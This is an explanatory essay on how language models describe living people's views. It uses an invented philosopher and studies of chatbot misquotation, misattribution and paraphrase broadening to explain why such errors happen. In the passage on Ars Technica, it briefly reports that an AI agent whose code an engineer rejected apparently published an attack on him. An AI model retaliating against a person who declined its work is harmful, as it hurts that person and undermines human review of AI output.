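# How language models should characterize the views of real living people

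## What is a model doing when it describes someone's views?

Characterizing a person's views means telling a third party what that person thinks about some question. Journalists, biographers and textbook writers have long done this. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do it too when a user asks what a named scholar, politician or commentator believes, or how far one economist agrees with another. The person described (the subject) is often alive and usually doesn't know that anyone has asked. The answer draws, well or badly, on the subject's record, which is everything they have publicly written or said that is relevant to the question.

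### Training memory and retrieved documents

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a large language model as a computer program that can generate continuations of a given piece of text. A chatbot's reply is one such continuation. Given the user's question, the program computes how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next, adds one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a vast set of numbers that developers adjust during training. According to *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI trains its models on publicly available text from the internet, information from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, then adjust them further in post-training so that it answers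 questions usefully.

A model that answers from training memory has only its weights to go on. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), these encode a "facsimile" of the world's philosophical literature, including primary and secondary texts, popular articles and informal commentary. The word is generous, because a reader could look up what a philosopher wrote in a real facsimile. During training, the philosopher's article, a critic's reading of it and a blogger's reading of the critic all adjusted the same weights, with no label to show which was which.

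Many assistants can also fetch documents when a user asks a question, which is called retrieval. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for a feature of the company's Claude models, presents search as a way to get information from after the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training text. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research* explains that the system determines from the user's prompt whether a search makes sense, generates queries, analyses the results and returns an answer with links. The fetched pages become part of the text that the model continues, so it can draw on the subject's actual words, and readers can use the links to check the answer against them.

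Even when a model retrieves a correct page, its weights still shape every word of the reply, so the answer can be wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a guide to chatbot errors from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, reports that when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in May 2025 who the Pope was, it named Francis, who had died, and cited a page that correctly named Leo XIV. The model probably relied on its training instead of the page. Microsoft's Copilot made the opposite mistake. It accurately cited a 2023 news story and so left Sweden out of NATO, which Sweden had joined in 2024.

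### Five kinds of statement

Suppose a user asks about Ada Brandt, an invented philosopher who will serve as the example throughout. Her record is short. In 2018 she published an article arguing that "no AI system in existence today is conscious." In a 2025 interview she said, "I am less sure about the systems still to come." She has never addressed legal rights for AI. An answer about her can contain five kinds of statement.

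| Kind | A good sentence | A bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quote | In her 2018 article Brandt wrote, "No AI system in existence today is conscious." | Brandt wrote, "Machines will never be conscious." |
| Paraphrase | Brandt argued in 2018 that the AI systems of the time were not conscious; in 2025 she said she was less sure about future ones. | Brandt argues that AI cannot be conscious. |
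| Inferred view | Brandt has not addressed legal rights for AI. If she thinks rights require consciousness, which she has not said, her 2018 article would count against rights for the systems of that time. | Brandt opposes legal rights for AI. |
| Placement | On the systems of 2018, Brandt was more sceptical than philosophers who thought their consciousness an open question. | Brandt is on the sceptical fringe of her field. |
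| Evaluation | One objection to the 2018 article is that it examines only the systems of its day and so gives little guidance on later ones. | Brandt naively denies that AI is conscious. |

A direct quote from Brandt is true only if she used exactly those words. If she never said "Machines will never be conscious," quoting her as saying it would be false even if she believed it.

Paraphrase allows more room, but its limits are hard to state. In *Weak Speech Reports*, Abreu Zavaleta gives the example of a speaker, Anna, who says that Bob and Carla passed the exam. We can truly report Anna as having said that Carla passed, which is less than she said, but not as having said that either Carla passed or pandas are cute, even though that also follows logically from her words. Abreu Zavaleta argues that no current account of speech reports explains the difference. A true paraphrase may therefore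 say less than the speaker did, within limits, but not more. The bad paraphrase of Brandt drops the date and turns "is not" into "cannot be", a far stronger claim. A paraphrase that gave only the 2018 article would be true of 2018 but would mislead anyone who wanted to know her current view.

An inferred view is true if Brandt would hold it when asked, but her record can't settle that. Readers can check whether the model marked the inference as one and whether the premises are Brandt's. In the table, the premise that rights require consciousness is not hers, as the good sentence makes clear. Silence on a question is not evidence of a view, though models have treated it as such. Yezza and colleagues describe how Perplexity, an AI search service, answered the question of whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. It found nothing on the matter in the coverage of 1tv.ge, a Georgian news site,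 and concluded that according to 1tv.ge he had not.

Where a model places someone in a debate depends on other people's views as well as that person's own. A model could describe Brandt's views accurately and still misplace her because it was wrong about the rest of the field. Calling her views "fringe" is a claim about how many philosophers disagree with her, and neither her article nor her interview includes that number.

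An evaluation is about the merit of the view, so no fact about what Brandt believes can make it true. It is only as sound as the reasons given for it. An evaluation becomes a problem when it appears in what looks like a paraphrase. Without "naively", the bad sentence would be an ordinary, if sloppy, report of her position.

### How descriptions of people go wrong

The toolkit grew out of a larger exercise, described in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Yezza and colleagues sorted the errors into types, several of which concern people.

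Some errors are misquotations. A model can fabricate a quote that nobody said. When asked about Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, Gemini put "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" in quotation marks, but the source it cited didn't contain that phrase. A model can also alter a real quote. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, as calling the tariff dispute a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." The journalist who checked the answer noticed that several news outlets had reported Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, so ChatGPT probably put quotation marks around a paraphrase. Or a model can attribute an exact quote to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the cited article correctly attributed those words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

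Errors in paraphrase are harder to notice. When asked about the French politician Marine Le Pen, ChatGPT described Jordan Bardella, her successor as party leader, as lacking "experience". According to the Spanish broadcaster's evaluator, the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The substitution turned a criticism of Bardella himself into a fact about his short career, which would be true of any young politician. A careless checker would miss the change because the two words seem interchangeable.

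Models also sometimes repeat an opinion without saying whose it is, or credit it to the wrong source. Leaving out whose words or idea something is, when that matters, is suppression. Copilot did this when it stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, an opinion that the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra had given in an interview. Crediting the words or idea to someone else is misattribution. Copilot attributed to the German broadcaster ZDF a claim about climate change and the Los Angeles fires that Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, had made. Misattribution can also put a whole organisation on one side of a dispute, as when Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics based on opinions that were not SVT's.

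Out-of-date statements, like the one about Pope Francis, are a separate type. They may be the hardest type to spot when they concern people's views, because a philosopher's second thoughts, unlike a pope's death, may appear in only one interview.

### Three standards of correctness

All these errors are departures from a source, so calling them errors assumes that a description should be faithful to the record. Anyone with the documents can check this by comparing the description with what the subject wrote and said. But people's views can change before the record does. If Brandt changed her mind last month and told only her students, a description that matches the record is wrong about what she thinks.

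The endorsement test relies instead on the subject's own judgment of whether the description states their view correctly. Its best-known form comes from the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport, whose advice the philosopher Daniel Dennett turned into four rules for criticism. The Marginalian's *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014) reproduces them. The critic must first restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement, followed by anything learned from the target, before offering any rebuttal, an order that keeps evaluation out of the paraphrase.

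Taken literally, Rapoport's first rule requires more than accuracy. If people wish they had put their view the way a model did, they didn't put it that way themselves. If a model fixed a gap in Brandt's 2018 argument without saying so, she might thank it, but it would have credited her with reasoning that isn't in the article. This is a reason for developers to be careful if they use subjects' verdicts to train models.

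People are also imperfect judges of their own opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 passers-by in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. The experimenters then secretly reversed two of the statements, using a lightly glued slip of paper, and asked participants to read out and explain their answers. 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it. Participants missed about a third of the reversals even when their ratings were at the ends of the scale. The size of the effect varies a lot with the procedure. In a later American study, *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one experiment and 41% in another. A philosopher reading a summary of her own article is surely a better judge of her views than the passers-by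 were of theirs, but a senator reading a summary of an old vote on fisheries may not be.

The remaining standard relies on informed readers. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2011), adapted the idea after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could state conservative arguments but conservatives could not state liberal ones. Caplan proposed joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians. A description passes this "ideological Turing test" if readers who know the position cannot tell it from an adherent's statement of it. The test can catch a caricature that gets every fact right but that no adherent would write.

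The ideological Turing test suits camps better than individuals. Brandt may be the only person who holds her exact combination of views, and Caplan conceded that his criterion was weaker for "highly idiosyncratic views". Style also affects whether someone passes. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian who had tried to pass as a liberal, and had mostly failed, attributed this partly to rhetoric that was too mild and partly to readers already knowing who was writing.

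An experiment with Dennett himself shows that an answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues further trained GPT-3, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, on Dennett's works. They put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett, then asked readers to pick Dennett's real answer from a set of five. Experts on his work picked correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Dennett's own answers were certainly faithful to him, yet they failed the readers' test nearly half the time.

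No single standard fits all five kinds of statement. Direct quotes and paraphrases should be judged against the record, even if the subject objects, since a politician may disown a remark that was recorded. An inferred view has no statement to check it against, so the subject's own answer is the best evidence available. Placement also requires comparison with other people's records, because a commentator who sincerely accepts the label "moderate" may still be far from the middle. Caplan's test is most useful for checking whether a restated argument keeps its full force. An evaluation doesn't have to meet any of the three standards, as long as the reader can tell it is an evaluation.

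### Why it matters that the subject is alive

A living person can qualify their earlier work at any time, so a description of their views that was right when the model's training ended can be wrong by the time a user reads it. By contrast, scholars may find a new letter by Kant, but he can no longer qualify the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

Living people can also respond to descriptions of their views. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Anna Strasser, one of the experimenters, said they chose Dennett over Kant partly because they could ask him what he thought of the generated answers. Dennett died in April 2024, so nobody can now ask him about a new description of his views. The philosopher Paul Arthur Schilpp built a book series, the Library of Living Philosophers, on the same advantage. Each volume collects essays on one thinker and sends them to that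 thinker for a reply, so that the philosopher acts as "both defendant and judge". In *Paul Arthur Schilpp Introduction*, Schilpp acknowledged that philosophers had often answered searching questions about their meaning without ending the controversies. He hoped only that the replies would stop the grosser misreadings, and it is fair to expect about the same from the endorsement test for a language model.

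Unlike Kant, a living scholar can also suffer harm from what a chatbot says about her. If an assistant tells a conference organiser that Ada Brandt opposes legal rights for AI, she could lose an invitation over a question she has never discussed. She can't see the organiser's chat, so she can object only if she finds out about the claim some other way.

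## How often do models misquote or misdescribe people?

The rate varies a lot with the task. In a 2026 test of whether models could tell who wrote a sentence, the best models named the right person about a quarter of the time. When assistants with web search quoted people in answers about the news, about one answer in eight contained a serious misquotation. The best evidence on paraphrase comes from summaries of scientific research, where some models hardly broadened the researchers' claims, while others broadened them in most summaries.

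### Answering from memory

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify who a quote is from. The researchers drew two balanced sets from a corpus of 500,000 quotes, whose authors were 82% White and 64% male. One set has 7,964 quotes by 2,968 authors, split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other has 7,656 quotes by 3,324 authors, split equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. Models recognise famous authors more often, so a raw comparison between groups would partly measure fame. The researchers therefore matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names.

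They tested 11 models on the quotes with two prompts. In the direct prompt, they asked who wrote the quote. In the indirect prompt, they asked for a brief summary of the context in which the quote was written, leaving the model to decide whether to mention the author. They ran both prompts with and without a helper list of five quotes and their authors, which always included the quote in question.

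With the direct prompt and no help, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the first set and 22.6% of the second. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well, but at least six of the models scored under 10% on both sets. GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the first set, so it named the wrong person about 60% of the time. If the concern is misattribution, that error rate is more troubling than the low accuracy, because a model could give no name when it can't identify a quote.

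Accuracy also differed by race and gender. In the first set, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about ten percentage points more accurate on quotes by White men than on quotes by any other group, and models did worst on quotes by Black women. In the second set, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

One possible explanation is that White men's quotes appear online next to their authors' names more often. Berman and colleagues searched for 3,188 full quotes together with their authors' names and found similar numbers of results across the groups. That makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an exact search misses shortened and reworded versions. Errors in the group labels are a smaller worry. Many labels came from two language models that agreed on an author's race or gender, but a hand check of 200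 authors found only two with wrong labels.

The indirect prompt exposed a different failure. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the first set fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, so it often left out names that it could have given. Berman and colleagues measured this suppression in two ways:

- **Omission suppression** is the probability that a model names nobody in response to the indirect prompt without help. For GPT-5.1 it was 47.1% for White men and 63.9% for Black women. Averaged over all the models, it was about 10 points higher for Black men and White women than for White men, and 15 points higher for Black women.
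- **Evidence-conditioned suppression** is the probability that a model fails to name the right author in response to the indirect prompt even though the prompt contains the name. GPT-5.1's rate was between 3.6% and 4.6% for all four groups in the first set, but in the second it ranged from 4.2% for White authors to 12.1% for Asian authors. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick failed for 15.1% of White men's quotes and 25.6% of Black women's.

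A model that doesn't name the author without help may not know who it is, so evidence-conditioned suppression is the better measure of omission. Even then, leaving out the name isn't obviously a mistake. Berman and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they had told the models to answer in at most one sentence, which leaves little room for a name. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the overall rates. The omission also seems easy to fix when the model has the name. When the researchers added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the assisted prompt, every model named the right author almost every time, whatever the group.

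AttriBench is a hard test of memory, and its results don't carry over easily to ordinary use. The researchers turned off reasoning, the working that some models write out before they answer, or set it to the minimum where they couldn't turn it off. No model could search the web, and an assistant that could look up a sentence would probably do much better. The source corpus also includes dead writers, such as C. S. Lewis and Charlotte Brontë, and the results don't separate them from living ones. Most importantly, the test gives a model a quotation and asks whose it is, while a user who asks what Ada Brandt thinks starts with her name. A model might summarise her 2018 article well and still not recognise a sentence from it.

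The questions in OpenAI's PersonQA do start from a person's name, but they cover publicly known facts about the person, not their opinions. In the April 2025 system card describing its tests of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. o3 also got more answers right than o1, because it made more claims overall. All three models are now long out of date, but the figures are still a reason not to assume that each new model will be more reliable about people than the last.

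### Quotes and opinions in answers about the news

The broadcasters' study was much closer to ordinary use because the assistants could search the web. According to the EBU, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in May and June 2025, and asked them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added questions. In all, 271 journalists graded more than 3,000 answers, counting an issue as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

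Overall, 45% of answers had a significant issue of some kind, 31% had a serious sourcing problem, and 20% had a significant accuracy problem. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure because 72% of its answers had such a problem, compared with 24% or less for each of the others. The three overall percentages aren't specific to errors about people, so a wrong death toll for an earthquake counts just as much as a misquoted minister.

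Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with it and another 28% had a smaller one, for a total of about two in five. The rate of significant problems was 20% for Gemini, about 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity, and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted people least often.

One of the worst examples is Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as warning of "drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she said "savage pay cuts", which is blunter and sounds more like a union leader. The answer also quoted a city council spokesperson, but the BBC couldn't find that statement anywhere.

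The journalists also judged whether each answer made clear what was fact and what was someone's opinion. They found a significant problem in 6% of answers and a smaller one in another 17%. Copilot, for instance, presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it.

The assistants had more trouble with questions of opinion than with simple questions of fact. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant issue, compared with 14% for "Where is Elon Musk from?"

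The 12% figure is a share of answers, so an answer with one bad quote out of five counts the same as an answer whose only quote is bad. The share of individual quotes that were seriously wrong may well be lower. The rate also ranged from 2% to 25% depending on the broadcaster, and the EBU thinks that differences in how strictly people graded probably explain some of the variation in its results. The study didn't grade human journalists' articles in the same way, so we can't use it to compare how often assistants and reporters misquote people. Many of the people in these questions were world leaders, whose words are widely reported, so the study is weak evidence of how an assistant would handle a scholar with one article and one interview.

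The assistants seem to have improved. The BBC ran a similar test on its own in December 2024, and between then and mid-2025 the share of answers in its sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is rough, since the BBC used paid versions of some assistants the first time, and it rests on only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

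There is less evidence from after 2025. When the EBU called for stronger rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 results. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a newer British test that put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently. The questions included civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, so the test doesn't measure how well chatbots describe a person's views.

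### Invented quotes in print

Some invented quotes have got past writers and editors. In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, director of the non-profit Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. The New York Times reported in *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* that the sections it reviewed contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotes. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgments that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He said the errors were accidental and took full responsibility for them.

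The newspaper checked with the people Rosenbaum had quoted and found different kinds of error. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she "never said" a passage comparing language models to a mirror. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotes supposedly from her book weren't in it and were also wrong. One began "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth", but she doesn't think emotions are reactions at all. The philosopher Lee McIntyre had said only the first half of the quote attributed to him. He told the newspaper that the ideas fitted his work, and that someone could fairly describe it in those words without the quotation marks. His quote would therefore pass the endorsement test as a paraphrase, but Barrett's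 would not. A count of fabricated quotes would include both cases, even though only Barrett's quotes misstate what the person thinks.

The other case involved the technology news site Ars Technica. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. The article attributed quotes to Shambaugh's blog post about the episode, but he said in a statement that Techdirt reproduced that he had never written them and that Ars Technica hadn't contacted him. Ars Technica took the article down later that day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

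Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotes and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two named authors, apologised to Shambaugh for misrepresenting his words and took "full responsibility" in a post that Daring Fireball (2026) quotes. The site fired him at the end of the month.

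Neither case shows how common the problem is. One came to light because a newspaper contacted the people quoted, and the other because the subject read the article himself. Both also involved published text. If a chatbot invents a quote from an obscure scholar in a private conversation, nobody who could spot the error is likely to see it.

### Paraphrase

Misquotation is fairly easy to count, because a checker only has to compare the quotation with the source. Paraphrases are harder to check, because someone has to judge whether two different sentences make the same claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, simplified this judgment by looking only at how broad the claims were. They had ten models summarise abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals.

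They counted three kinds of broadening. A summary could turn a finding about particular people into a claim about a whole category, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turn a finding into a recommendation. In one trial, for example, two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and didn't mention the doses, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

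Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many of the newer models' summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 of 100 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
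| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Models differ greatly in how much they broaden claims. Across the whole study, none of the Claude models made significantly broader claims than the originals, while LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened nearly every claim that could be broadened. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested that way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user who wants a faithful account of someone's argument might well add such an instruction.

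Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with human experts, using the summaries of 100 medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries weren't significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times the odds for an expert's. The comparison was hard on the models because it left out the Claude models and included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries were also an unusually strong benchmark, since, as Peters and Chin-Yee point out, specialists writing for other specialists have less reason to hype a result than university press offices do.

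Some of this broadening is arguably harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from saying that coffee "did not" increase a kind of irregular heartbeat to saying that it "does not", which plenty of scientists would consider a normal way to report a result. They judged summaries against the original text and didn't ask whether the broader claim was also true. That choice is debatable for medical findings but clearly right for people's views. Even if later AI systems aren't conscious, it doesn't follow that Brandt said so. A summary of her 2018 article that drops "in existence today" makes the same kind of error as a summary of the dulaglutide trial that drops the 26 weeks.

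Still, medical results are not philosophical or political positions, and the models in this study were given the text. A model that relied on its memory of Brandt's article could do worse. Neither Peters and Chin-Yee, nor Berman and colleagues, nor the EBU asked models to paraphrase the stated positions of living thinkers and counted the distortions. Such a test would have to check for more than overly broad claims. Brandt said she had become less sure only about "the systems still to come". If a model reported that she had become less sure about existing AI systems, the paraphrase would be wrong even though it was no broader than her claim.

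## Why do models get people's views wrong?

Most research on why models make things up is about plain facts, such as birthdays and the titles of papers. Some of its explanations apply well to people's views, and others only partly.

### Facts that rarely appear in the training text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts about a person, so a model that has never seen the date can only guess or decline to answer.

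Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often such guesses go wrong. It applies to a base model, meaning one that has been through pre-training but not post-training. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **N** is the number of training examples. Each is a question with either an answer or "I don't know".
- **s** is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by N.
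- **W** is the number of possible wrong answers to a question.
- **δ** is the model's miscalibration, which here means how far its probabilities stray from the frequencies in the training text. It has nothing to do with how confident the model sounds.

Suppose the training text gives 100 million birthdays, counting repeats, and 20 million of them appear only once, so s is 20%. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about half a percentage point, and the third is about 1.5 points. Subtracting both from 20% means a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million birthdays and the same 20% share, the third term grows to about 12 points and the minimum falls to about 8%.

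Birthdays that appear only once in the training text show roughly how many later ones will be new to the model, though they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, about a fifth of those that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives dates for those people as often as the training text does, and nearly all of its guesses are wrong.

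The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way and that the training text contains no errors. Real text violates the last two assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate. But post-training can produce a model that the theorem doesn't cover. A model that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated in this sense. Chatbots still guess, partly because common tests give no credit for saying "I don't know."

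Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and Miao and Kearns tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained very simple models, which choose each item in a list based only on the item before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Larger language models fine-tuned on short biographies also hallucinated more when more of the facts appeared only once. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%.

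The theorem applies less well to views than to birthdays, because views follow patterns. A philosopher who has argued that no current AI system is conscious probably doesn't think that today's chatbots suffer. A model can therefore guess many views better than chance. But it is then presenting a guess as a report, and the pattern behind the guess may be a stereotype about the person's group.

Questions about views also tend to have fewer possible answers. If the choices are yes and no, "Does Brandt think that current AI systems are conscious?" has one wrong answer. W is 1, the second term is 2, and the right-hand side falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If there are five positions she might hold, W is 4, and the theorem still guarantees nothing unless s is above 50%. The earlier version has a similar weakness. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of it guarantees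 nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements the text leaves out.

It's also unclear what counts as seeing a view once. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's version treats paraphrases as the same statement. By that count, if three newspapers had each paraphrased Brandt's 2018 claim, the model would have seen it four times, including her article. But those paraphrases wouldn't help it quote her. The theorem fits direct quotes much better than the gist of someone's view, because a person's opinion doesn't determine their exact words and there are countless wrong wordings.

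How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 types of question about invented subjects, counting any answer other than a refusal as a hallucination. The models hallucinated more often on types of question where a simple formula could convert their internal representation of the subject into their representation of the answer. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84, depending on the model. Such a formula gives some output for any name, including one the model has never seen. The questions were about factual attributes, so the result is only weak evidence about opinions. But if a model has a shortcut from "economist at a free-market think tank" to "opposes the minimum wage", it may well use it for economists it knows nothing else about.

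### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, does this. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and then strengthened or weakened them to see how the answer changed.

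When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any conversation, it continued with pickleball. That is a reasonable continuation, since such sentences usually end with a sport. When they asked it in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Their explanation has three steps:

1. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming one.
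2. "Can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, pushed it towards an apology.
3. Batkin's name activated features for unfamiliar names, which strengthened the "can't answer" features enough for the apology to win.

In the question about Michael Jordan, features for a known name suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

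The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the information to answer. The researchers asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, so the model gave a plausible guess for someone who works on deep learning. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, it declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

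If questions about opinions work the same way, moderately well-known people are probably at the greatest risk of having their views misdescribed. A model has read a lot about a president's views and may decline to describe a stranger's. If someone asks what Ada Brandt thinks about legal rights for AI, her name could be just familiar enough to keep the model from declining.

Many scholars seem to be in this middle range. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 models' knowledge of thousands of people, tools and other named things. A model got credit for recognising someone only if it gave a specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. On average, 40% of the models recognised a working researcher, compared with over 95% for winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal. A model that can give one correct fact about a person may still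 be unable to describe their views.

Asking a model whether it knows someone doesn't solve the problem. Li and Shi had models say which of two names they recognised better. Each model's choices followed how widely known a name was among all the models (a correlation of about 0.6), but among names the model knew, its choices had almost no relation to how accurate it was about those people. The models almost always preferred a name they knew to a fictional one, so the question can catch an invented person, but not a real person like Karpathy, whose name a model recognises but whose views it gets wrong.

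The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be strong. But there is similar evidence from other models. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported signals for known and unknown names that affected whether a chat model refused. The signals came from the base model, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

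Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, changed a familiarity signal in Google's Gemma-4-12B. Turning it down raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and turning it up cut refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero. Brzezinka also looked at 11 other models. None of them refused, even though all four model families carried a signal that separated real names from made-up ones, so a model can apparently have the information it needs to abstain without using it. Qwen3-14B, for example, answered every time, though it was right only 16% of the time even about the most-viewed tenth of a set of Polish names.

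### Namesakes, old views and second-hand accounts

Sometimes a model has accurate information but attaches it to the wrong person. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave models documents about different people or things with the same name, and the models often merged those people or things into one. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) took 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people, and had models write biographies from retrieved passages. Llama-2 13B, an old Meta model, combined the birth date of a swimmer named Dick Hanley with the death date of a Dick Hanley from American football.

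Every statement in that biography was true of some Dick Hanley, so a checker who took them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Human annotators found that Wikipedia supported 95% of the statements in a sample of Llama-2's biographies, but only 78% when all the statements in a biography had to fit one person. For the ChatGPT of the time, the figure fell from 98% to 92%. Newer models may well do better, but checking statements one at a time can miss the same error in descriptions of people's views. If a critic and a supporter of AI rights were both called Ada Brandt, an answer could cite each accurately but wrongly present them as one philosopher who had changed her mind.

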